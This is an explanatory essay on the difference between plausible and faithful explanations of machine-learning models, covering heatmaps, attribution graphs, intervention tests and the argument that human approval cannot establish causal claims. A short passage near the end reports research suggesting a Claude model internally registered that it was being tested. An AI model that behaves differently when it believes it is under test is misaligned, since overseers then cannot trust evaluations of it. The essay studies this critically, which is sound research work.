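# Faithful and plausible explanations of model behaviour, and what visualisations may claim

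## What an explanation of a model claims

An explanation of a machine-learning model is anything someone offers as an account of why the model produced a particular output. It can be a coloured picture, a few marked words, a diagram or a paragraph of text. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, give the example of a system that processes a prisoner's court documents and arrest record and recommends for or against release on bail. If its recommendation was based on the words "white" or "black", the court would have to know. Doctors who use software to help with a diagnosis also need to know which of the patient's characteristics the prediction is based on.

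Researchers judge an explanation of a model by its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human text, should define and evaluate the two separately. The reason is easier to see once we know what a model computes and what a person claims by explaining it.

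### From input to output

The models in question are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. Software first converts the input, say a sentence or a photograph, into a list of numbers. A first layer of multiplications, additions and a few simple non-linear steps turns that list into a new one, a second layer does the same to the result, and so on until the last layer yields the output: a label, a score, or a probability for each possible next word. Engineers call the lists in between activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, set out this scheme in a form that fits on one line. For a model with *n* layers and input *x*,

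a₀ = x,  aₖ = fₖ(aₖ₋₁) for k = 1, …, n,  and the output is y = aₙ.

Engineers choose the general shape of the functions fₖ but do not write them by hand. Training adjusts the numbers inside them, called weights, until the outputs on a large set of examples are acceptable. According to Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers need only design the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its models' strategies are spread over billions of computations for every word written and "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

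A developer can print out every weight and every activation, but the printout doesn't explain anything, partly because it is so long and partly because most of the individual numbers have no meaning that a person could name. A single unit of a network (one position in an activation, also known as a neuron) may respond to several different things. The Distill article *Feature Visualization* (2017) examined the image classifier GoogLeNet and found a unit that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies, so a high number at that unit leaves open which of them is in the picture. In text models, each layer also mixes information between neighbouring words, which makes the numbers harder to interpret. Wiegreffe and Pinter give the example of a list of numbers at the position of the word "movie" that is only 80% constructed from "movie", with the other 20% coming from "the" and "good".

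It is also unsafe to assume that a model does what a person would do. Sharkey and colleagues collect cases where this assumption fails. Image models have recognised elephants by their skin texture more than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2) learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves. The researchers who trained it might have expected something like carrying digits, and they understood the network's method only in retrospect.

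Every explanation of a model replaces nearly all of the model's numbers with something a person can understand. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that an explanation is an approximation and loses information by definition.

### The forms an explanation takes

The most familiar form of explanation is the heatmap, which colours each part of an input by its attribution score, a number representing how important that part was to the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter show a heatmap of a film review that uses attention weights as scores. The model computes these weights as it processes the review, and they determine how much the numbers at each word's position contribute to later computations. A model that predicts five stars might put large weights on "loved" and "good" and small ones on "the" and "and". A heatmap over the pixels or regions of a photograph is often called a saliency map.

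A highlight marks certain words and leaves the others unmarked, without shades of colour. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it as a binary mask, a 1 or a 0 for every word, to which someone attaches the meaning that the words marked 1 were important to the decision. The mask becomes a claim only when someone presents it as a reason for the decision.

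Text is the easiest form of explanation to read, and engineers can produce it in different ways. They can train a separate generator on explanations that people wrote, ask a language model to explain its own answer (a self-explanation), or start from the model's activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method of the third kind, the natural language autoencoder, which is a pair of language models. The first turns an activation into text, the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and training rewards the pair for an accurate rebuild. The accompanying technical paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), notes that this training does not explicitly reward text for being faithful, or even readable. The passages nevertheless look like plausible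 accounts of what happens inside the model, and they sometimes mention details that were never in the input.

A feature image concerns one unit of the model, not one output. To make it, a program starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would raise the unit's activation, changes the pixels accordingly and repeats. *Feature Visualization* reports that this procedure alone produces something close to static, so people who use it add constraints that push the result towards natural-looking pictures. In GoogLeNet, the images suggested a progression through the layers. Google Research's 2017 post announcing the article, also titled *Feature Visualization*, describes this progression as edges, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

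The newest of these forms is the attribution graph, a diagram of a model's internal features. A feature here is a pattern of activation that researchers have matched to a recognisable concept, and the graph links the features that seem to have contributed to one output. Anthropic drew one for a question asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It runs from features for "Dallas is in Texas" to a separate concept, that the capital of Texas is Austin, and then to the answer "Austin". Anthropic said in 2025 that even on short prompts the method captured only a fraction of the total computation, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of tens of words.

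Colouring the word "loved" red and drawing an arrow from Texas to Austin produce very different pictures, but both invite the reader to infer that the marked part affected the model's output, which could have been different without it.

### Causal claims and correlations

That inference is a causal claim about what would happen to the output if a named part of the input or the model were changed. The direct way to check it is an intervention, which means changing only that part and observing the output.

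A correlation is much cheaper to find, and it answers another question. Joshi and colleagues work through the difference with the example of a language model that refuses some requests. They take their scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted questions about cause and effect into three rungs of a ladder:

- Do certain activations go together with refusals? To answer this, a researcher only has to record what happens on many prompts.
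- Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? This calls for an intervention.
- On this one prompt, where the model complied, would a different activation have led it to refuse? This is a counterfactual question, about an event that did not take place.

Evidence from one rung does not settle a question on a higher one. If the activations at some layer predict refusals almost perfectly, an observer can use them to tell that a refusal is coming. But the layer may not cause the refusal, because an earlier layer may encode something else that influences both the activations and the refusal. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. Researchers cannot distinguish a confounder from a real influence by passive observation, however many prompts they collect, but they can do so by overwriting the activations and running the model again.

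Anthropic ran a test of this kind on its Dallas diagram. Researchers replaced the "Texas" features inside the model with "California" features, and the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step in the diagram contributes to the model's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test on a generated text explanation, according to which Claude Opus 4.6 was preparing to end a couplet with "rabbit". They rewrote the rabbit parts of the text to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the change worked only about half the time and some of the verses were garbled.

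An intervention supports a claim about the change the researcher made, and little else. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate this with activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher might copy activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and check whether the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". If it does, the copied activations carry whatever distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment provides no evidence about what the prompts share, such as the requirement that the answer be a city. Nor does it show that only the patched component could have changed the answer, since other routes through the network may have the same effect.

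Specialists do not always keep their wording within these bounds. In a pilot study of 50 papers on the internal workings of models, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims with the evidence behind them and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The count depends on how strongly one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and they attribute the gap to a young field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. A red patch on an image is even easier to over-read than the careful prose of a research paper.

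### A classifier small enough to check by hand

With a large network it takes an experiment to find out whether a causal claim holds. It is useful to have a case where a reader can settle the matter with a pencil. The input is a fictional film review from Jacovi and Goldberg, who used it to show how a highlight can conceal the real basis of a decision:

"Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short."

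A toy classifier, with weights invented for this example, sorts reviews into positive and negative. It adds 1 to a review's score if the review contains "interesting", subtracts 2 if it contains "Iran" and subtracts 0.5 if it contains "disappointed". Other words don't affect the score. The classifier labels the review positive if the total is above zero and negative if it is below zero.

| Input | Sum | Total | Verdict |
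|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 1 − 2 − 0.5 | −1.5 | negative |
| Without "disappointed" | 1 − 2 | −1.0 | negative |
| Without "Iran" | 1 − 0.5 | +0.5 | positive |

The second and third rows are interventions. Removing "disappointed" leaves the verdict negative, while removing "Iran" flips it. It is therefore wrong to say that the classifier rejected this review because of the word "disappointed", if that means it would otherwise have accepted it. The word does lower the total by half a point, so a causal claim has to specify whether it concerns the total or the verdict.

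The toy classifier also shows how a correlation can mislead. The word "short" has zero weight, so deleting it never changes a total. But if reviewers who write "disappointed" often write "short" as well, somebody who tallied thousands of verdicts without looking inside the classifier could find "short" more often in negative reviews than in positive ones, and might colour it red.

A classifier of film reviews could learn to treat the word "Iran" as a sign of a negative review if the reviews in its training data that mentioned Iran happened to be mostly negative. This is a poor rule, since nothing about the country makes a film bad. But once training has turned that correlation into a weight, the weight is one cause of the classifier's outputs. A causal claim about a model can therefore be true even when the model's rule is a poor one.

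Real networks are more complicated than this toy model, in which each word contributes a fixed amount whatever the other words are, so the effect of deleting two words is the sum of the effects of deleting each. Jacovi and Goldberg list that kind of independence among the assumptions behind the use of heatmaps, and they explicitly decline to endorse it. The simplification is useful here because it lets us show the whole process, leaving no doubt about what produced the verdict.

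Someone who saw the sentence and the negative verdict, but not the weights, would probably give "disappointed" as the reason, because it is the only word of complaint in the review, while "Iran" just names what the film is about. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people tend to avoid giving a word like "Iran" as a reason, because a judgement on that basis looks controversial or unethical. Most readers would therefore find a highlight on "disappointed" sensible and see a highlight on "Iran" as a fault in the explanation, when it actually exposes a fault in the classifier.

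Wiegreffe and Pinter imagine asking an AI system why it predicts rain. It might cite cloud formations, or it might answer that the god of thunder is angry. The clouds are a much more satisfying explanation. But if the system really did base its forecasts on the god of thunder, its designer would badly need to know, and a plausible explanation about clouds would hide the defect.

The reader who settles on "disappointed" has relied on knowledge of English and of how people write reviews, without looking at any of the model's weights, so it is unclear what the reader's conviction shows about the model.

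## Plausibility and faithfulness defined

In the second section of their 2020 paper, Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, so an interpretation here is an explanation. By these definitions, the highlight on "disappointed" is plausible but not faithful.

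Researchers have to ask people how plausible an explanation is, and the answer depends on whom they ask. A film fan will probably reject "Iran" as the reason for a negative verdict, while an engineer who has seen many classifiers pick up odd rules may find it believable. Faithfulness is a relation between the explanation and the model, so once it is clear what the explanation claims, its accuracy does not depend on the reader.

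Both definitions are imprecise. People can find an explanation convincing as an account of how the model decided, or as a reason to think the decision was right. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues record definitions of both kinds in *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence*. The word "Iran" may convince the engineer that the classifier follows a bad rule, but it won't convince anyone that the film is bad. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the field had no standard definition of "reasoning process", so researchers have to supply one before they can test whether an explanation is faithful.

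### Where the words come from

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the term "faithful interpretability", as far as they know, to a 1985 volume by Harrington, Morley, Šcedrov and Simpson, *Harvey Friedman's Research on the Foundations of Mathematics*. That is a book about mathematical logic, where an interpretation is a translation between formal theories. It turns each sentence φ of a theory T into a sentence φ* of another theory S, in such a way that S can prove the translation of everything T can prove. *Recursive functions and existentially closed structures* (2017), a paper in logic, calls an interpretation faithful if the reverse also holds, which comes to this:

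T proves φ if and only if S proves φ*.

A sentence is a theorem after such a translation if and only if it was one before. This criterion does not involve people or neural networks. Explanations of models cannot meet such a strict standard because they are approximations.

The word took on its present meaning in machine learning. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented a method called LIME, which explains a complicated model *f* by fitting a simple model *g* that behaves like *f* on inputs close to the one in question, *x*. The simple model might be a short decision tree or a weighted sum. LIME looks for a *g* that makes

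L(f, g, πₓ)

small, where πₓ measures how close other inputs are to *x*, and L measures how badly *g* imitates *f* among the close ones. At the same time the complexity of *g*, written Ω(g), has to stay low enough for people to follow. For a tree, Ω might be the depth, and for a weighted sum the number of weights that are not zero. Ribeiro and colleagues call a close match in this neighbourhood "local fidelity".

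A year later Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, divided explanations into descriptive and persuasive ones. (Jacovi and Goldberg's bibliography marks the paper as withdrawn.) A descriptive explanation matches the model as closely as its format allows. A persuasive explanation gives up some of that match to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or powers of attention. Jacovi and Goldberg treat Herman's "persuasiveness" as another name for plausibility. But on Herman's definition, an explanation that is as faithful as possible cannot count as persuasive, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg rate faithfulness and plausibility separately, so an explanation can score high on both.

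The terms "plausible" and "faithful" appear in a dispute about attention weights, the scores behind some heatmaps of text. Jain and Wallace found that they could often replace a model's attention weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction, and they concluded that attention is not explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that whether it is depends on what one wants from an explanation. They cited Cynthia Rudin, who defined explainability as a plausible but not necessarily faithful reconstruction of a decision, and Mark Riedl, who compared it to the stories people invent to justify what they have done. The existence of other weights that give the same prediction is a real worry if the aim is faithfulness, but not if the aim is plausibility, which should be tested by asking people. Jain and Wallace had not done that. Wiegreffe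 and Pinter confirmed that such weights exist for some classification tasks, although they are harder to find when one has to train a whole model to produce them.

The terminology is not fully standardised. Jacovi and Goldberg list "fidelity" and "descriptive accuracy" as other names for faithfulness, but "fidelity" often has a narrower meaning, the rate at which a simple stand-in model gives the same outputs as the original. A stand-in could match the original on every output and still compute them in a different way.

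In research on summarisation and on hallucination (fluent output that the input or the facts do not support), "faithfulness" instead means how far the output agrees with the text that the user supplied. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this "input faithfulness" in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, and report that many researchers confuse it with faithfulness to the model's reasoning. If a model summarises a news article and adds a date that the article does not contain, the summary is unfaithful to the article. A correct explanation that the model took the date from its training data would still be faithful to the model's reasoning.

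### The four combinations

An explanation can be both plausible and faithful, only one of the two, or neither. The toy classifier from the previous section, which has weights of +1 for "interesting", −2 for "Iran" and −0.5 for "disappointed", illustrates each case. It classifies both reviews below as negative, and the explanation given for each is its highlighted word.

| Review | Highlighted word | Plausible to most readers? | Faithful? |
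|---|---|---|---|
| "I left the cinema disappointed." | disappointed | yes | yes |
| "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." | disappointed | yes | no |
| The same review of the film about Iran | Iran | no | yes |
| The same review of the film about Iran | about | no | no |

The word "disappointed" appears twice in the second column, and a reader can't tell from the highlight alone which of the two is faithful. In the short review, it is the only word with a weight, so without it the total would be zero and the classifier would have no basis for a negative verdict. In the longer review, the verdict stays negative without it.

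Faithfulness comes in degrees, so the answers in the last column are also cruder than they need to be. "Disappointed" lowers the total of the longer review by half a point, so the highlight on it is more faithful to the classifier than the highlight on "about", which has no effect.

By 2021 the independence of the two properties was familiar enough that *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) mentions it in a parenthesis. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) had already reported that a real network's trained attention weights were "mostly plausible but poorly faithful". Crowd workers compared trained and untrained versions of the weights in about 700 judgements. They found the trained weights sensible 93.3% of the time and the untrained ones 87.9%. When they had a preference, they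 chose the trained weights about twice as often. But when the researchers used the trained weights to search for the word that most influenced the output, they needed about 17 tries on average, more than a random search would have taken.

Sun's more recent doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), supports this with a comparison of three kinds of highlight. Highlights that link whole phrases did best on most measures, but Sun found a trade-off between their agreement with people's own highlights and their comprehensiveness, which is how much the model's confidence drops when the highlighted words are removed.

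### A generator trained on human explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate plausibility without faithfulness with a text generator, separate from the model, that learns from human-written explanations to write a sentence about each of the model's decisions. They say that plausibility dominates in such a system and that faithfulness is not guaranteed.

The reason lies in what the generator receives. Sun describes a common design, called predict-then-explain, in two steps:

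ŷ ~ p(ŷ | x),  z ~ p(z | x, ŷ).

The model samples an answer ŷ given the input *x*, and the explanation *z* then depends on *x* and ŷ. The formula for *z* does not include the activations that led to the answer.

Suppose an engineer attaches a generator of this design to the toy classifier. People asked to justify a negative verdict on the film about Iran would probably write that the reviewer was disappointed by its length, and a well-trained generator would write something similar. The engineer then changes the classifier's weight for "Iran" to 0 and its weight for "disappointed" to −2. The review's total becomes 1 − 2 = −1, so the verdict is still negative, but "disappointed" now decides it. The generator's inputs, the review and the verdict, are unchanged, so it has no basis for writing anything different. Its explanation, which was wrong about the old classifier, is now roughly right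 by luck.

Even without a guarantee, the generated text may be true, because a model trained on sensible data may well rely on the words that people would mention. But the quality of the text doesn't show whether the model relies on them, so finding out requires examining the model.

### The judge and the worst case

The second case in Jacovi and Goldberg's paper concerns recidivism. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario", because a court may act on that belief.

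They don't spell out the comparison with the other combinations, but it can be illustrated with an invented defendant whom the model rated a high risk mainly because of his postcode. If the explanation names the postcode, it is faithful but looks terrible. The judge will probably discount the prediction, and the defence has something to challenge. If the explanation names the number of pages in his file, which had no influence, the judge learns nothing about the model but is unlikely to rely on it either. If the explanation names three earlier convictions, the judge has a reason that any court would recognise, and nobody has a motive to look for the postcode that still drives the prediction.

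So a plausible but unfaithful explanation hides the fault and removes the suspicion that might have led someone to find it. Jacovi and Goldberg are still right to write "may", because an absurd explanation could also do harm by making a judge throw out a sound prediction. The ranking also depends on the setting. Wang and colleagues cite work by Agarwal and colleagues that describes faithfulness as critical in areas such as medical diagnosis and crime prediction, and plausibility as more important in storytelling and some educational uses.

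Jacovi and Goldberg partly blame researchers for the danger. Most papers they looked at did not name the property under evaluation, and a judge who knows little about machine learning cannot be expected to guess it. Jacovi and Goldberg also cite a 2019 study by Kaur and colleagues as evidence that even experts tend to put too much trust in the faithfulness of explanations.

### Readable explanations and bad models

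Readability is easy to mistake for faithfulness or plausibility, but it guarantees neither. One of Herman's examples is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a verdict, built to imitate a more complicated model. A researcher might build a tree 40 levels deep, then cut away everything below level 10. A tree with 10 levels of questions has at most 1,024 end points, while one with 40 could have more than a trillion. The cut makes the tree easier to read but generally less faithful. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, see the same conflict throughout the field and recommend that systems let users trade simplicity for more detail. Readable text can also be implausible. Most people would doubt the explanation "The classifier rejected this review because it mentions Iran", even though it is short and clear.

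An explanation's faithfulness is also independent of the model's accuracy. Rizzo and colleagues recall a well-known image classifier that learned to recognise huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful heatmap for this model would colour the snow and leave the dog pale. The heatmap would look broken because the model has learned a bad rule. If users complained and the designer switched to a method that coloured the dog's face, the complaints would stop, but the classifier would still rely on the snow.

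Jacovi and Goldberg therefore insist that a method must be able to explain incorrect predictions just as well as correct ones. According to Wang and colleagues, one group sorted language-model answers by hand into three classes: faithful if the answer and the reasoning were both correct, unfaithful if only the answer was correct, and false if the answer was wrong. Under this scheme, no explanation of a wrong answer can count as faithful, although mistakes are what users most need explained.

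People also often accept explanations of wrong answers. In experiments for *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing explanations of image classifiers on people, participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. Some of those explanations may have been faithful, since a model can make a mistake for a reason that sounds good. But the result shows that a convincing explanation is weak evidence of a correct prediction.

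### A true account of the model can be false about the world

Scientists often train a model on data about some phenomenon and then explain the model in the hope of learning about the phenomenon. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, ask when that hope is justified. They write *f* for the phenomenon, *h*\* for the trained model and *g*\* for the explanation, and arrange them in a chain:

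f ← h\* ← g\*

Each arrow means "approximates", so the explanation approximates the model and the model approximates the phenomenon. Researchers check the link between model and phenomenon by comparing predictions with outcomes, and a model that passes is reliable. They check the link between explanation and model for faithfulness. Even a faithful explanation of a reliable model may not show how the phenomenon works.

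Oh and Jin argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model need not reveal the structure of the phenomenon, by which they mean its causes and mechanisms. Reliability measures only whether the model's outputs match the outcomes, and faithfulness measures only whether the explanation matches the model. A model could therefore match every outcome through a process that has nothing in common with the one that produces those outcomes in nature.

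For example, suppose a model forecasts rain very accurately from barometer readings, and a faithful explanation names the reading as the basis of the forecast. This is a true causal claim about the model, because entering a different reading changes the forecast, but moving the barometer's needle does not change the weather. A more accurate model or a more detailed explanation would not make the reading a cause of rain. Oh and Jin make the same point about diagrams of a network's internal circuits, which give more information than a list of important inputs, but only about the network and not about what it predicts.

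Some philosophers hold that reliable tracking is enough for certain kinds of knowledge. Oh and Jin agree about prediction, since one can be justified in believing an accurate forecast without knowing why it is accurate. They also allow that explanations of models can give scientists hypotheses about how a phenomenon might work, provided that something outside the model supports them, such as established theory, evidence from systems that scientists already understand, or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. This seems fair to current practice because, as Oh and Jin point out, a scientist who found that a network relied on some feature would not publish a claim about the phenomenon's mechanism without checking it in one of these ways.

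A doctor who reads a heatmap of a scan is in a similar position. The heatmap may faithfully show which region raised the model's estimate of disease, but whether that region contains any disease is still a medical question.

### Usefulness and trust

An explanation can help people make better decisions even if it is false. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system that shows this. It colours parts of a text to explain a model's answers, choosing random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon find the coloured punctuation unconvincing and stop accepting the answers that come with it, so they make fewer mistakes than they would without the system. The colours help because they indicate whether the answer is correct, but every explanation is false because the model did not base its answers on the coloured words or punctuation.

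Jacovi and Goldberg admit that no real system would behave so neatly, but they point out that any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' decisions, whether or not the explanations are faithful. Faithfulness does not guarantee usefulness either. Sun tested whether highlights could show if a language model had used the text supplied to it, and found that highlights with high faithfulness scores were not necessarily good indicators. The thesis therefore treats faithfulness, plausibility and utility as separate dimensions, each with its own tests.

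Trust is an attitude to the model, and an explanation can raise or lower it. Wiegreffe and Pinter mention studies in which explanations generated after the fact increased people's trust in a system, and the participants in *HIVE* preferred a model with explanations to one without. Herman counts trust among the persuasive goals because it depends on how users think and what they prefer. A convincing explanation can also reduce trust. Someone who knows that image classifiers often rely on backgrounds might believe the heatmap with the coloured snow at once and refuse to use the husky classifier again. That explanation is both plausible and faithful, but a company that judged explanations by how much users trusted the product would have a reason to replace it.

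## Why human approval cannot establish a causal claim

Someone who blames the toy classifier's negative verdict on the word "disappointed" may be completely convinced and still be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg turned this observation into a rule: people's opinion of an explanation should play no part in testing whether it is faithful. They justified the rule in only a few lines. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

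1. A faithful explanation makes an accurate causal claim about one particular model.
2. A person who rates an explanation sees the input, the output and the explanation, and judges them by prior beliefs about what makes a good reason.
3. The rating would therefore be the same if the model had worked differently inside.
4. A result that would be the same either way cannot decide between the alternatives.

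If all four are true, approval cannot establish the causal claim.

The first premise comes from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, where Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful method as one that accurately describes causal information about the decision process. The second is also mostly theirs. They write that human judgement measures plausibility and that labels people supply reflect beliefs about what the model should do. Premises 3 and 4 are a reconstruction. Jacovi and Goldberg instead use a dilemma to argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". The four-premise version is useful because some objections defeat the dilemma but not the four premises.

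### What a rater relies on

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If all cats are animals and no animals can fly, then no cats can fly. The same argument about birds is just as valid, but people are more likely to call it invalid because its conclusion is hard to believe.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, examined how belief bias affects people who study a model. They showed crowd workers questions with short Wikipedia passages and asked them to mark the words that a model would give as its answer. One of the models had learned to answer with the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. The workers saw the model's answer after every question. Even so, workers without an explanation predicted the model's answer only 16% of the time and marked the correct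 answer to the question 48% of the time. They seem to have been answering the question themselves instead of predicting the model's answer.

The workers did much better when the researchers highlighted the ten words with the highest attribution scores, predicting the silly model's answer 58% or 69% of the time, depending on the attribution method. With a model that usually answered correctly, the method that reached 69% did slightly worse than the other (79% against 84%), so a study of that model alone would have favoured the other method. The workers could check their predictions against the model's real answers, but someone who rates a single heatmap has only prior beliefs to go on.

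On some rating scales, people score how well an explanation matches their own beliefs. In *Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue against using plausibility as a criterion for explanations. A later version of their paper draws on a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours in 25 scans with the help of a model and its heatmaps. They also scored each heatmap from 0 to 10 on how closely the coloured area matched their own clinical judgement.

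The third premise is easiest to check on the two versions of the toy classifier from the previous section. Both reject the review of the film about Iran, but "Iran" decides the verdict in the original and "disappointed" decides it in the altered version. If "disappointed" is highlighted for both verdicts, a rater has no basis for rating the two highlights differently. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the general point that people judge explanations using prior knowledge that is independent of the model, so a score for agreement with that knowledge provides no useful information about the model's mechanism.

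This holds only as long as the explanation stays the same. A method that tracked the model would have highlighted "Iran" for the original classifier, and readers would have rated that highlight lower. So ratings can vary with the mechanism, but only if the method responds to it, and whether it does is what the researcher wanted to find out. In Jin and colleagues' causal diagram, the model and the explanation method together produce the explanation, and comparing it with a human explanation produces the plausibility score. Once the explanation is fixed, its plausibility score is statistically independent of its faithfulness score.

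Premise 4 is a general rule about evidence, and good experiments on models follow it. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model could still have answered "Austin", which would have counted against their diagram. For that reason, Šekrst and Geld (2026) use this experiment as their benchmark in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

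Interventions can also fail to establish the claim they are used to support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported generated texts that described a Claude model as believing it was being tested. They then edited prompts to be more realistic and steered the model towards or away from this awareness, and their measure of it changed as they expected. Šekrst and Geld object that an internal state that registers artificial-looking prompts would have responded in the same way. The experiments are good evidence that some state distinguishes tests from real use, but they do not show whether that state is a belief about being tested.

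### How much a convincing explanation should change one's mind

Premise 4 describes an extreme case. In practice faithful explanations might convince people somewhat more often than unfaithful ones, and then approval is worth something. Bayes' rule gives the amount. If F means that an explanation is faithful and R is a result, such as a reader being convinced, then

P(F | R) = P(R | F) · P(F) / [P(R | F) · P(F) + P(R | not F) · P(not F)].

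With invented figures, suppose that 30 out of 100 explanations are faithful, so that the probability before any test is 0.30.

| Result | Faithful explanations with this result | Unfaithful explanations with this result | Probability of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| It convinces readers | 24 of 30 (80%) | 42 of 70 (60%) | 24/66 ≈ 0.36 |
| It convinces readers, and someone selected it to convince them | 27 of 30 (90%) | 63 of 70 (90%) | 27/90 = 0.30 |
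| It passes an intervention test | 27 of 30 (90%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 27/41 ≈ 0.66 |

The probability depends on the ratio between the two percentages. People find more explanations convincing in the second row than in the first, but their approval is not evidence of faithfulness, because unfaithful explanations convince them just as often as faithful ones. The intervention test is also imperfect. Deleting a word might change a verdict because it garbles the sentence, so a fifth of the unfaithful explanations pass in the example.

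Selecting which explanations to show can make approval almost useless as evidence, even when nobody intends to deceive. An engineer might try three versions of each explanation and show the most convincing one. If each version independently has an 80% chance of convincing readers when the explanation is faithful and a 60% chance when it is unfaithful, at least one version will convince them for about 99% of faithful explanations and 94% of unfaithful ones. Approval then raises the probability that an explanation is faithful from 0.30 to only 0.31. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, describes the common practice of presenting individual examples that look reasonable and may be cherry-picked.

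Asking more people adds limited evidence because readers who speak the same language and have read similar reviews share the beliefs that make "disappointed" look like a good reason. Ten convinced readers would raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.88 if their opinions were independent, but would raise it no more than one reader does if they all judged in the same way.

### Coloured words and coloured punctuation

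Jacovi and Goldberg devised a thought experiment to show that measuring how well people perform with an explanation doesn't test its faithfulness either, although it looks more objective than asking what they think of it. Their imaginary system colours random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 trivia questions correctly, and a user working alone would answer 70 correctly. The model's 80 correct answers come with coloured words, and she accepts them. The other 20 come with coloured commas and full stops, so she distrusts them and answers those questions herself. If they are no harder for her than the rest, she gets 14 right, for a total of 94, which is better than she or the model could do alone.

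Every heatmap she saw was false, and a green or red light in its place would have served her equally well.

Jin and colleagues analyse the general case, in which the user either accepts the model's answer or falls back on her own. Let *m* be the model's accuracy and *u* the user's, and let *r* and *w* be the shares of right and wrong model answers that she accepts. If her own accuracy is the same on the questions where she rejects the model's answer, the accuracy of the two together is

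A = m·r + u·(1 − m·r − (1 − m)·w).

In the quiz, *r* is 1 and *w* is 0, so *A* is 0.94. If the explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong answers, so that she accepts 90% of both, *A* falls to 0.79, slightly less than the model achieves alone. Whenever *r* equals *w*, *A* lies between *m* and *u*, so the pair cannot outperform its better member, as Jin and colleagues prove. The user benefits from a gap between *r* and *w*. Faithfulness does not appear in the formula, so her score can't measure it.

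### The five guidelines

Jacovi and Goldberg recommend five rules for anyone who tests whether explanations are faithful:

1. State which property you are evaluating, and use a method that suits it. If researchers conflate plausibility with faithfulness, users may rely on a property that nobody tested. The same goes for people who design explanation methods.
2. Do not use people's judgement of an explanation's quality. That judgement measures plausibility, for the reasons given above. People cannot supply correct explanations for training or comparison either, because they would have to understand the model first.
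3. Do not use labels that people have provided. Such labels reflect what the model should have done, whereas a method has to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones.
4. Do not take a developer's word that a model is "inherently interpretable". This is a claim like any other and needs the same tests. Attention weights had this reputation before the dispute over their faithfulness.
5. Do not infer faithfulness from how well users perform. The punctuation example shows that their performance reflects how closely an explanation's plausibility follows the model's correctness.

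The third rule excludes comparing a method's highlights with human ones, a widespread practice that doesn't look like asking for people's approval. Jin and colleagues describe how researchers collect the human highlights once and let a program do the comparison, which saves the cost of a user study. A common measure is intersection over union, the number of words that both the person and the method mark divided by the number that at least one of them marks. If the person marks five words, the method marks four and they share three, the score is 3/6, or 0.5.

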